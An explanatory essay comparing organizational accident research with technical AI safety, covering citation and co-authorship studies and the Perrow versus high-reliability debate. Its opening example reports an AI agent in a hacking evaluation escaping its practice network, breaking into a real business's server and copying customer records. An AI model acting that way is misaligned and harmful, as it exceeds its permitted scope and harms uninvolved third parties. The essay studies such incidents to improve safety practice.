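# Why organizational safety research and machine learning safety research rarely cite each other

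## The two fields and the questions each asks

Organizational safety research, or accident research for short, is the study of how organizations cause, prevent and recover from accidents. Sociologists, psychologists and engineers have pursued it since the late 1970s, mostly in nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and the chemical industry. Researchers in technical AI safety try to prevent unintended or harmful behaviour by studying and changing machine learning systems themselves, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of this research dates from after 2015. By most accounts the two groups seldom read each other's work, although both study how dangerous technology goes wrong.

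### One accident, two investigations

Suppose an AI company wants to know how well its newest model can break into computers. It hires an outside firm to build a practice network and hide a string of text on one of the machines for the model to find. The model runs as an agent, which means it takes actions on a computer by itself, in this case for hours. Its instructions state that it has no internet access, but somebody at one of the two firms left a connection open. The agent fails to reach its target on the practice network, searches outside it, gets into a real business's server by guessing a weak password, and copies the customer records. Tests at the AI company Anthropic went wrong in much this way, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

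A technical AI safety researcher would start with the model and ask whether it worked out that the business was real. Agents of this kind write out their reasoning as they go, so the researcher can read it, though it may leave out things that affected the behaviour. A stronger test is to edit the evidence, for example by adding a plain sign that the server belongs to a stranger, and rerun the model from a chosen point in the record. If the model now stops, ignorance was a large part of the problem. If it carries on, the problem is more than ignorance. The researcher might also examine the numerical activity inside the model, search its training for the origin of the habit, and ask why earlier tests gave no warning. Anthropic did all of these things in the alignment assessment of its own incidents that it published in September 2026.

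An accident researcher would probably ask how the firms ran the test before reading the transcript. Who was responsible for checking that the network was sealed, and did each firm believe the other had done it? Was anyone watching the logs while the agent ran? Had an earlier run touched an outside address, and if someone reported it, what happened to the report? Could the engineer on duty have halted the test a week before a product launch without an executive's approval?

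One organization can ask both sets of questions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account, focuses on a misunderstanding with the testing partner, internet paths that nobody had validated and the lack of real-time monitoring. But the two sets of questions lead to different repairs. If an organization only retrains the model, the connection stays open for the next model, and if it only seals the network, it still has a model that will attack strangers when it gets the chance.

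### Four traditions of accident research

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He classifies systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a linear system, the opposite of a complex one, faults do not interact unexpectedly; on an assembly line, for example, a fault in the middle does not combine with one near the end in a surprising way. Coupling is tight when a system has little slack, so that steps must follow in a fixed order without delay and there are few substitutes. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, describes a dam as linear but tightly coupled, because when part of it fails, people understand what has happened but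 still cannot contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in a way that baffles the operators and spread before anyone understands them. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, though the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone.

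Perrow concludes that systems of this last kind will have accidents, perhaps rarely, that no management can fully prevent, and that society should therefore abandon, scale back or redesign some of these systems. His theory is narrower than its fame suggests. He separates these "system accidents" from component failure accidents, which are far more common and which people could have prevented, and he denies that the Challenger shuttle, Bhopal or Chernobyl disasters were truly system accidents. By that standard, the runaway test is a doubtful case. An open connection that someone could have checked looks like an ordinary component failure, although the agent's route from a dead end on the practice network to a stranger's server somewhat resembles an unplanned interaction.

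High reliability research began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, partly in response to Perrow. A high reliability organization is one that runs hazardous operations with very few serious accidents, and the researchers wanted to know how such organizations do it. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that she and her colleagues started with US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They relied on intensive case studies because they had decided that questionnaires were of little use when nobody yet knew what to ask. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a steep military hierarchy on the carriers that flattened out during flight operations. If the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck saw danger, he had the authority and the obligation to suspend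 flights without asking a superior, and nobody punished him if he was wrong.

Later researchers condensed such findings into five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise. Roberts concedes that contributors have never agreed on what makes an organization "high reliability", and that most studies begin by choosing organizations that already seem reliable, which makes it hard to tell which of their habits make them so. Still, the carrier finding raises the question of whether a junior engineer at the company in the example would expect thanks or trouble for stopping the test over a false alarm.

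Resilience engineering shifts attention from accidents to ordinary work, and studies how people and systems adapt to keep work safe when conditions depart from the plan. *RAG*, a chapter on measuring resilience, divides this capacity into four abilities: to respond, to monitor, to anticipate and to learn. The underlying idea is that time and resources are always short, so people constantly adjust what they do, and their adjustments are always approximate. *Resilience Engineering Concepts and Precepts*, an early book in the field, attributes failure to these same necessary adjustments rather than to a breakdown. Successes therefore need studying too. *Resilience Engineering* points out that an operation that fails once in 10,000 times succeeds the other 9,999, and resilience engineers want to know what people did those times. *Resilience is a verb* (Woods, 2018) offers as a model space shuttle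 mission control, whose staff practised for anomalies while expecting that the next one would match nothing they had practised. In the runaway test, a resilience engineer would want to learn how the engineers usually catch a bad network setting, and what was different this time.

System safety is the engineering discipline that identifies and controls hazards across a whole system, including its people and management. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, its best-known current theorist, defines a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident when the surrounding conditions are unfavourable. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that this definition is meant to direct designers towards conditions they have some control over. For example, an AI company cannot make every business on the internet use a strong password, but it can ensure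 that an agent with orders to attack has no route to the internet, so the hazard is that route.

Leveson also treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls, and accidents often occur when the model does not match the process. The example fits this pattern, since the staff believed that the network was sealed and wrote this into the agent's instructions, and a long series of decisions then relied on it. Such accidents can happen even when no part is broken, so system safety engineers regard safety as an emergent property, which depends on how parts, people and rules are arranged and cannot be determined by examining each part separately.

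### The branches of technical AI safety

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes AI safety as a fuzzy term that has come to refer mainly to technical research, and it explicitly leaves out legal, political and social research. If the field's boundary excludes the study of organizations, then some of the distance between the two fields results from how AI safety is defined.

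Much of the work falls into four branches. Robustness research studies systems that generally perform well but fail when an attacker has prepared the input or the setting differs from the one in training. For example, a model might behave properly in an obvious simulation and in an obviously real network, but go wrong in a test that contains signs of both. Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside a model by turning its millions or billions of numbers into something a person can grasp. A researcher could use interpretability tools to look for evidence that the agent's internal state was inconsistent with its written assurance that everything around it was simulated.

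Alignment research aims to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This is difficult because training usually rewards a measurable score, and a system can score well without doing what was intended. In the imagined accident, the company wanted the agent to find the secret string within the exercise, but the agent pursued it regardless of that limit. In one family of methods, reward learning, the model learns what its objective should be, so developers need not write it out in full. Evaluation tests what a model can do and what it tends to do, often before release. The accident happened during the first kind of evaluation, a test of hacking ability. It would raise doubts about the second kind, because no earlier test of the model's conduct had predicted it.

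### What a citation shows

Authors usually cite works they think are relevant, but they do so for many reasons, such as giving credit, supplying background, disputing a claim, or satisfying a reviewer. A reference list doesn't record the reason for each citation.

Ideas can also spread between fields without a citation. Anthropic's first account of its incidents refers to "a blameless postmortem culture" and to "defense-in-depth" without crediting either phrase to anyone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists blameless investigation among the practices of high reliability organizations. A citation index would therefore miss an AI company's use of an idea familiar to accident researchers. Still, this is weak evidence of contact between the fields. Corporate announcements rarely include references, and software engineers have held blameless reviews for years, so the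 writer may have picked up the phrase at work.

Conversely, a paper can cite work it barely uses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has a passage on high reliability organizations and safety engineering, a literature that in its words "indirectly speaks to our aims". A simple citation count would give that passage the same weight as a paper that took its whole method from the carrier studies. Researchers can also cite each other regularly and still understand each other poorly. Perrow and the high reliability researchers cite each other, yet Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, judged that the two schools had "talked around each other" because neither had defined its key concepts carefully.

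For reasons like these, some researchers who measure divisions between fields avoid citations. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) chose to measure co-authorship, objecting that citation data are noisy, directional, and an imperfect signal of how readers received a work. Direction matters because "rarely cite each other" makes two claims, one about each field, and one of them can be true simply because of timing. No accident researcher writing in 1984 could have cited machine learning safety research, a field that barely existed until 2015. Co-authorship, however, is a very strict test, since people can learn from each other's papers for decades without writing one together.

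### Three claims that writers run together

Authors who complain about the separation tend to move between three claims without saying so: that the two fields do not cite each other, that they do not know each other's work, and that they would gain from knowing it. Dobbe scanned the literature on AI systems and the policy proposals, and found it evident that the lessons of system safety "have yet to be absorbed". That is a claim about knowledge or use, and it rests on one scholar's reading. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe that work on AI risk has paid far less attention to organizations than to the capabilities of the systems, and argue that organizations need the attention. Kroll and colleagues complain of neglect and list the benefits of correcting it. These writers are well informed, but they also advocate bringing accident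 research into AI, and none of them offers a count of citations.

Testing the first claim requires counting citations in both directions and estimating how often two fields of this size and age would cite each other anyway. No published study seems to have done this for accident research and technical AI safety. Testing the second requires interviews, reading lists, or traces of borrowed ideas. The second claim is false as a universal statement, because *Epistemic Norms* discusses the high reliability literature by name, but how common such knowledge is remains an open question. The third claim is the hardest to support, because it requires cases in which an idea from one field would have improved what people in the other did.

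Any one of these claims can be true without the others. An alignment researcher may know Perrow's book well but leave it out of a paper because a theory of nuclear plants doesn't help in choosing a training objective. The researcher isn't ignorant of the work, and perhaps nothing is lost by not citing it. Or a laboratory that has never heard of the carrier studies may work out for itself that junior staff should be able to stop a test. It neither knows nor cites the research, but it loses only the time it took to reach the same conclusion, plus whatever went wrong in the meantime.

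### AI ethics, a third community

Some of the best measurements of a divide in AI research come from Roytburg and Miller, who compare AI safety with AI ethics rather than with organizational safety research. AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use, and ask who bears the harm. They are closer to accident researchers than technical AI safety researchers are in one respect, because they look for the causes of failure in institutions as well as in models. But their central concern is justice, so they may object to a hiring program even if it works exactly as its owners want, without incident.

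The overlap can make citation counts misleading. Dobbe applies Leveson's ideas to predictive policing and to a Dutch government system for detecting benefit fraud. Kroll and colleagues write about responsible AI, and they reject the framing of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, a concern that has driven much technical AI safety work. A paper on AI that cites Leveson may therefore come from an author who works outside technical AI safety and disapproves of much of it. Counting every AI paper together would make the two fields look closer than they are.

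Roytburg and Miller's figures have a different limitation, because their sample came from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and the ethics and security of AI, and included none of the journals in which accident researchers publish. The study can therefore show how AI safety relates to a neighbouring field, but it offers only an analogy for how AI safety relates to accident research.

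## What citation and co-authorship counts show

No published study appears to count the citations between accident research and technical AI safety in either direction, although researchers have done quantitative studies of both fields. Accident researchers have mapped their literature often enough for *An overview of scientometric mapping for the safety science community* (Li, Goerlandt and Reniers, 2020) to review the methods and tools. Quantitative studies of AI safety have multiplied since *AI safety* (2020), an early survey undertaken because the field lacked one.

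The available evidence is indirect. Bibliometric studies, which measure research through its publications, citations and co-authorships, cover either a neighbouring pair of fields or AI safety by itself.

### Who writes papers with whom

The most detailed study is Roytburg and Miller's comparison of AI safety with AI ethics, which measures co-authorship and includes no safety science journal. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Many of these were irrelevant. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on papers they had labelled by hand, the safety list matched 41% of the papers it should have excluded, and the ethics list matched 56%. They then had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics,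 which left 6,442.

The keywords also determine each paper's label. A paper that matched only safety keywords is a safety paper, one that matched only ethics keywords is an ethics paper, and the 609 that matched both are mixed. An author's label depends on all of their papers. Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. They then measured homophily, the share of links that join researchers in the same group. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

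The share of links that stay within a group is higher overall than for either group alone, because each link between the groups counts against both of them but only once against the total. Suppose there are 1,000 links between two safety authors, 773 between two ethics authors, and 361 between a safety author and an ethics author. (These counts are illustrative, since Roytburg and Miller report only percentages.) Overall, 1,773 of the 2,134 links stay within a group, or 83.1%. The safety share excludes links between two ethics authors but includes all 361 links between the groups, so it is 1,000 out of 1,361, or 73.5%. The ethics share, calculated the same way, is 773 out of 1,134, or 68.2%.

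If authors had the same link counts but chose partners regardless of camp, they would still pair with someone from their own camp about 51% of the time. The baseline for the 83.1% is therefore 51%, not zero.

A harder problem is deciding who counts as a safety author or an ethics author, because more than half of the 4,564 people in the network have published on both sides. Yet the three percentages are consistent with each other only if every link in the calculation joined authors labelled safety or ethics, with no mixed category. Two authors who have published exclusively on opposite sides can't have written a paper together, because that paper would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Every link between the two camps must therefore involve at least one person with a mixed record, whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one camp by a rule they don't explain. Their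 description of the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused" on one side can't be quite right, and a different rule might change the figure considerably.

Roytburg and Miller still found a real separation, with homophily in their network well above what two kinds of randomized network, known as null models, produced by chance. One kind keeps every link but randomly reassigns the safety and ethics labels. The other keeps each author's number of co-authors but randomly changes who they are.

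Their results on distance are weaker. About 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five links, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are, so by this measure an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be near a given safety researcher than near another ethics researcher. Safety researchers are closer to one another, with 23.6% of pairs connected within five links.

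The claim that a handful of people connect the two communities needs similar care. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors and found that 58.0% of them ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. (In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging to 5% of *papers*, but the underlying figures rank authors.) The shares for the randomized networks follow.

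| Network | Paths through the top 1% of authors | Paths through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Same links, shuffled labels | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Same number of co-authors, random links | 38.3% | 77.0% |

Shuffling the labels lowers the top authors' share by only about five percentage points, so most of the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. It arises because a few very prolific people connect everyone in this part of AI research.

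AI safety and AI ethics researchers publish at many of the same conferences but mostly don't write papers together. Accident researchers have their own journals, so they probably co-author papers with AI safety researchers even less often than AI ethics researchers do, but this is a guess.

### How often papers mention the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) applied a looser test of contact than co-authorship to the same two fields. They checked whether each paper referred to the other field at all. They collected 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Using a language model to read the full texts, they found that 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics and 75% of the ethics papers never referred to AI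 safety.

The model also scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. It scored 95.4% of papers low on both, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call these papers disengaged. About 40% of safety papers mention AI ethics, but only about 5% do more than mention it. Counting citations would therefore suggest a fair amount of contact between the fields, even though there is very little discussion.

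Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields, but a low score shows only that a paper didn't take them up. A paper on protecting an image classifier from doctored photographs may have no need to. The scores are also imprecise. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' own ratings first agreed with the model's at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their ratings where they found those reasons persuasive.

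Subject matter explains a lot of the pattern. None of the 59 papers that best connect the two fields deals with robustness against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do. The fields connect most on the question of what values an AI system should follow, where safety researchers have a training method and need to know whose preferences to put into it. If the same is true of accident research, the AI safety papers that cite it should mostly be about deployment, audits and how laboratories are run, and the main conferences have very few of those.

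### What published AI safety research consists of

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, covering 2020 to 2025. They wanted to find out whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities. One language model screened the papers by title and abstract, and another confirmed and coded the likely candidates, yielding 2,182 safety papers. The share of accepted papers that were about safety grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

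Interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398) account for 72% of the safety papers. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Silva and Oduro found 13 papers on auditing and third-party evaluation and 21 on policy and governance. Even if all 34 cited Perrow, they would make up less than 2% of the safety papers.

The kinds of evidence in these papers are just as unevenly distributed. A paper can use several kinds, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

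| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Accident researchers mostly use the kinds of evidence in the bottom three rows. They watch people at work, study systems in operation and reconstruct what went wrong. A researcher who measures how often a model resists an attack has little use for a study of flight decks, so the fields could rarely cite each other simply because they study different things. Someone who objects to what the fields choose to study is criticizing their research priorities, and adding references wouldn't address that criticism.

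Silva and Oduro's sample leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, and people who write about the organization of AI laboratories may well prefer those outlets. Their definition of safety is also deliberately narrow, centered on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. As a result, they and Roytburg and Miller classify largely different papers as AI safety, even though the two studies cover overlapping conferences. When Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers against their own definition, only 27.3% qualified, while 31.0% went into a category for reliability and explanation and 32.1% into general machine learning.

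A count of citations to accident research would also depend on how broadly machine learning safety is defined. A broad definition might turn up more citations, because work on the reliability of deployed systems is arguably closer to safety engineering than work on a model's internal representations is. Or it might only add thousands of papers on image classifiers and lower the already small share of papers that cite accident research.

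### Citation clusters and journals

Another approach is to define research areas by citation links. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science that groups papers this way. They looked for clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained safety keywords and at least half were AI papers, then discarded irrelevant clusters by hand. The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers. Three dealt mainly with robustness, two with interpretability and three with reward learning.

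The method made it almost certain that no cluster on accidents or organizations would appear, and none did. A cluster with more accident studies than AI papers would have failed the 50% rule, and a cluster about managing AI laboratories wouldn't have matched keywords such as "adversarial example" or "imitation learning". The absence of these clusters is therefore very weak evidence about how AI safety researchers cite.

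One leftover cluster contains 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI. Its second most-cited work is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by AI researchers who wanted to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems. The other three works in the top four are books about machines that match or surpass human intelligence: Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. Grouping papers by citations alone thus put an important technical agenda for AI safety beside futurism. None of the four works is a study of accidents, though four titles are a small sample and Toner and Acharya warn that this cluster is a grab bag.

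Estimates of safety's share of AI research also depend heavily on how safety is defined. Toner and Acharya estimated that it was less than 1%. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of the same research centre, later put it at 2%, or about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. The prominent clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which Roytburg and Miller would classify as ethics. ETO also reports that the average safety article has received 33 citations, twice the average for AI as a whole. That amounts to roughly a million citations, but nobody has published how many come from accident researchers.

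*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) covers 608 records from the Scopus database with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. Three quarters of them fall under computer science and about one in eight under social science, though a record can belong to several subjects. The paper lists the 17 sources with more than three papers, and none is a safety science journal.

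That is suggestive, but the search is more likely to find people who use the AI community's vocabulary. An accident researcher who writes about "automation" or "autonomous vehicles" in *Safety Science* may never use the phrase "AI safety". The largest source on the list, with 50 papers, is Springer's series of lecture notes in computer science, which may include the proceedings of safety engineering conferences.

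### Citation diversity in language research

Long-term data again has to come from another field, this time natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Much of today's work on language models comes from that field. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers in natural language processing and sorted the cited works into 23 broad academic fields. The share of citations going to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020.

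To sum up such changes in one number they devised the Citation Field Diversity Index (CFDI), a score from 0 to 1 for how widely a body of papers spreads its citations across academic fields:

CFDI = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of citations that goes to a given field, and the sum runs over all fields. The score is the probability that two citations picked at random go to different fields. Suppose a paper has 100 references, split 90, 5, 3 and 2 across four fields. The squared shares are 0.81, 0.0025, 0.0009 and 0.0004, which add up to about 0.81, so the score is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Moving ten references from the largest field to a fifth one raises the score to 0.35.

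For natural language processing, the CFDI fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, its lowest value on record, while in most fields it didn't fall. A score of 0.58 is slightly more diverse than an even split between two fields, and 0.31 is about the score when a single field receives slightly more than 80% of the citations. Researchers trained on this literature were reading a proportionally narrower range of work than their predecessors. But computer science grew enormously over those forty years, so researchers could have cited as much linguistics per paper as ever and the score would still have fallen if their reference lists grew longer and the additions came from computer science.

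The CFDI would also be poor at detecting citations to accident research. It doesn't register which fields receive the citations, so ten references to economics raise it as much as ten to accident studies. If the author in the example moved one reference in a hundred to accident research, a large change for that field, the score would rise only from 0.19 to 0.20. Accident research also isn't one of the 23 fields, so its papers would fall under sociology, psychology, engineering and business.

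### How many citations to expect

If somebody did the missing count and found 60 citations to accident research in 1,000 AI safety papers, that might not be unusually few. Accident research is a small field, and most fields of that size receive few citations from any one other field.

One way to judge the number of citations to accident research is to compare it with the number expected if authors cited without regard to field. If each of the 1,000 papers has 60 references, there are 60,000 references in all. If accident research makes up 0.5% of the literature that these authors could have cited, we would expect 300 citations to it. The 60 observed citations are then 0.2 times the expected number.

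The 0.5% figure is invented, and anyone doing the real calculation would have to justify the share they used. The database that Wahle and his colleagues used holds about 209 million papers on every subject. If 50,000 of those were accident research, its share would be 0.024% and the expected number of citations would drop to about 14. The same 60 citations would then be more than four times the expected number. Whether AI safety papers cite accident research less or more than expected therefore depends on whether the denominator includes papers on subjects like crop diseases. It presumably shouldn't, since no AI safety researcher would consider citing them, but deciding which papers such a researcher would consider citing comes close to assuming the answer.

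Even with a good denominator, a ratio below 1 would not be unusual. Wahle and colleagues found that fields cite themselves far more than others cite them, which leaves fewer citations for everyone else, so nearly every outside field will look neglected. A better test is whether AI safety researchers cite accident research less, for its size, than they cite other outside fields such as economics or control engineering. If all these fields have ratios of about 0.2, the low ratio for accident research needs no special explanation.

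Wahle and his colleagues asked whether natural language processing cites a given field more or less than the average field does. They found that it cites psychology unusually little. Psychology receives only 2.6% of the citations, five percentage points less than it gets from the average field. It is still the third most-cited field outside computer science, so a raw ranking would have placed it among the main influences.

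The same measure would need adapting for accident research. It subtracts one percentage from another, and both are close to zero for a tiny field, so even if no one cited the field, the difference would be a fraction of a percentage point. A ratio would work better. The calculation would also have to exclude work published after the citing paper, and it should compare papers on related subjects. Papers on auditing AI companies are a fairer test than papers on interpretability because their subject is closer to accident research.

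### Two reference lists

A hand count of two reference lists illustrates these problems. The count includes works that study how organizations or whole engineered systems cause, prevent or recover from accidents, and that belong to one of the four traditions of accident research or their direct forerunners. It excludes official accident reports and AI papers that borrow ideas from accident research.

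*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has 170 references, and none of them is to organizational safety research. The closest are a few papers that apply formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, to aircraft collision avoidance and road traffic. The absence could be chance, even though the paper's stated subject is accidents in machine learning systems. If accident research made up 0.5% of the citable literature, 170 references drawn at random would include an average of 0.85 such works, and would include none about 43% of the time. Roytburg and Miller's 58 references don't include any either, and the obvious reason is that they were writing about something else.

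A 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks gives the opposite impression. Six of its 147 references qualify: Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's book on the decision to launch the Challenger shuttle, an article on high reliability organizations by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, a paper on risk management by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, and a report on system safety in military aircraft. That is about eight times the number expected under the same 0.5% assumption. A looser rule that also counted three reports on nuclear accidents, a regulator's statement on safety culture, and two papers that apply organizational lessons to AI would double the total.

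The survey lists organizational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use, competition and AI systems that escape control, so research on such failures was directly relevant to it. *Concrete Problems* sets out research problems for people who build learning systems. This difference in subject could fully explain the difference between zero and six, but so could the seven years between the documents, during which AI companies became large organizations. Two reference lists aren't enough to separate these explanations. They do show that some people writing about AI safety have read the accident literature, but not whether any of the nearly 1,200 papers on interpretability or red-teaming cite it.

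## How accident research formed and divided

The 2023 survey with six references to accident research cites authors who disagree with one another. La Porte and Consolini wrote partly in answer to Perrow, and Leveson thinks both sides of that argument made the same mistake. An AI researcher who looks for a single theory of organizational accidents therefore finds several, each with its own founding cases and critics.

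### From disaster inquiries to *Normal Accidents*

*Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) says that engineers and psychologists dominated safety research until the 1980s, and names two sociologists, Barry Turner and Charles Perrow, as pioneers of the social study of risk. Turner, the earlier of the two, based *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) on the reports of British public inquiries, including the one into Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966. He argued that a disaster has an incubation period, often years long, in which warning signs accumulate and people overlook or misread them because they conflict with the organization's beliefs about its hazards.

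The Three Mile Island accident began on 28 March 1979, and Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. According to the retrospective essay *Learning from Normal Accidents*, he wanted to shake up the study of safety and make organization theory central to it. He largely succeeded, since most later researchers started from his book rather than Turner's.

Perrow believed that some systems will always have accidents, partly because of how they have to be controlled. *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019), which compares high reliability and resilience research, summarizes his argument. A tightly coupled system leaves no time for consultation, so someone at the centre has to set the steps in advance and everyone else has to follow them. An interactively complex system produces surprises that only the people near the equipment can understand, so they need the freedom to depart from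 the plan. A nuclear plant needs both kinds of control at once, and Perrow thought no organization could supply both for long.

He also distrusted redundancy, the practice of adding backups, because a backup is one more part that can interact with the others and may fail for the same reason as the original. The space shuttle Challenger later became the standard example. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets, and on a cold morning in 1986 both rings in one joint failed. The second ring had also made the managers more confident about launching.

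### The Berkeley project

The high reliability researchers started from organizations that had fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. In *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, Bourrier (2011) writes that the Berkeley group chose its cases deliberately. Besides aircraft carriers and air traffic control, it studied the electricity operations of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. She says the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was added later, but Roberts remembers it as one of the original cases.

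The group responded to the control problem by arguing that an organization can switch between a strict hierarchy and a looser one, as the carrier crews did when they relaxed theirs during flight operations. The researchers also favored redundancy, at least among people, because a sailor whose job overlaps with another's can catch the other's mistake.

The high reliability researchers claimed less than their later admirers did. They originally used "high reliability organization" to mean one that society expected to run without failure, because a single failure might end the whole industry. The group never counted NASA as one, and it did not set out to give advice. Gene Rochlin, one of its members, worried early on that the label implied a fixed standard of performance, and would have preferred "reliability-seeking". Companies eventually wanted the label for their public image, which is roughly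 what he had feared.

### How the two programs became rivals

Bourrier credits the political scientist Scott Sagan with starting the dispute. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan presented the two bodies of work as competing theories, one pessimistic and one optimistic, and tested them against the record of American nuclear weapons, including the handling of nuclear forces during the Cuban missile crisis. He found many near misses and sided mostly with Perrow.

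The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* ran a special issue on the question in 1994 and became the usual place to argue about it. The two sides disagreed even about whether their theories were incompatible. La Porte denied that there was any contest and called the Berkeley research a continuation of Perrow's, which Perrow denied. Perrow also suspected the Berkeley researchers of "going native", meaning that they had lost their objectivity by spending so long with the people they studied.

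### Why the dispute was hard to settle

Much of the evidence fits either theory. As Leveson and colleagues remark, a reader can take Sagan's near misses as proof that the country was lucky or that its defences worked.

Accident rates do not help much either, because major accidents are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that Perrow's side expects one at a certain kind of plant every 100 years, and the high reliability side expects one every 1,000 years. The chance of 30 years without an accident is 74% on the first view and 97% on the second, so a clean record over a whole career barely favours one view over the other. One plant would need to run for about 250 years without an accident before its record favoured the high reliability view by ten to one. A hundred plants could accumulate 250 years of operation in less than three years, but their records could be pooled only if the plants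 were all alike.

Leveson and her colleagues deny that they are. Perrow gave each industry a single position on his chart of complexity and coupling, though designs within an industry vary widely. They suggest that American nuclear plants looked uniform to him because one basic design had prevailed in the United States. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred a system's position partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If he did, the theory is circular, because a system with few accidents is classed as loosely coupled and then appears to confirm the prediction.

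Some of their other counterexamples are less damaging because Perrow was predicting only system accidents. They object that mining and oil refining have many accidents despite being low on the chart, while airliners and nuclear weapons have few despite being high on it. But a mine can have many roof falls without contradicting Perrow's prediction.

The high reliability cases have a similar problem with coupling. Leveson and her colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and spaced aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The Berkeley group studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the ships could usually delay a landing or divert a plane. If that is right, these systems were outside the class Perrow was worried about, and their good safety records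 are not evidence against him.

The two sides also gathered different material. Perrow and Sagan relied on documents, many of them written after something had gone wrong. The Berkeley researchers interviewed people and watched them work in places such as flight decks, where a week usually passes without a failure.

The dispute did produce good research. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues mention Scott Snook's study of two American helicopters that American fighters shot down by mistake over northern Iraq, from which he developed a model of how everyday practice drifts from written procedure. They still describe the debate as having ended in deadlock.

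### The system safety objection

Leveson and her colleagues thought that both sides had confused reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that something does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions, whereas safety is freedom from accidents. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring fails will stop many trains unnecessarily, so it is unreliable but safe. A chemical plant in which every part works as specified can still explode if the designers never considered what happens when two particular valves are open together.

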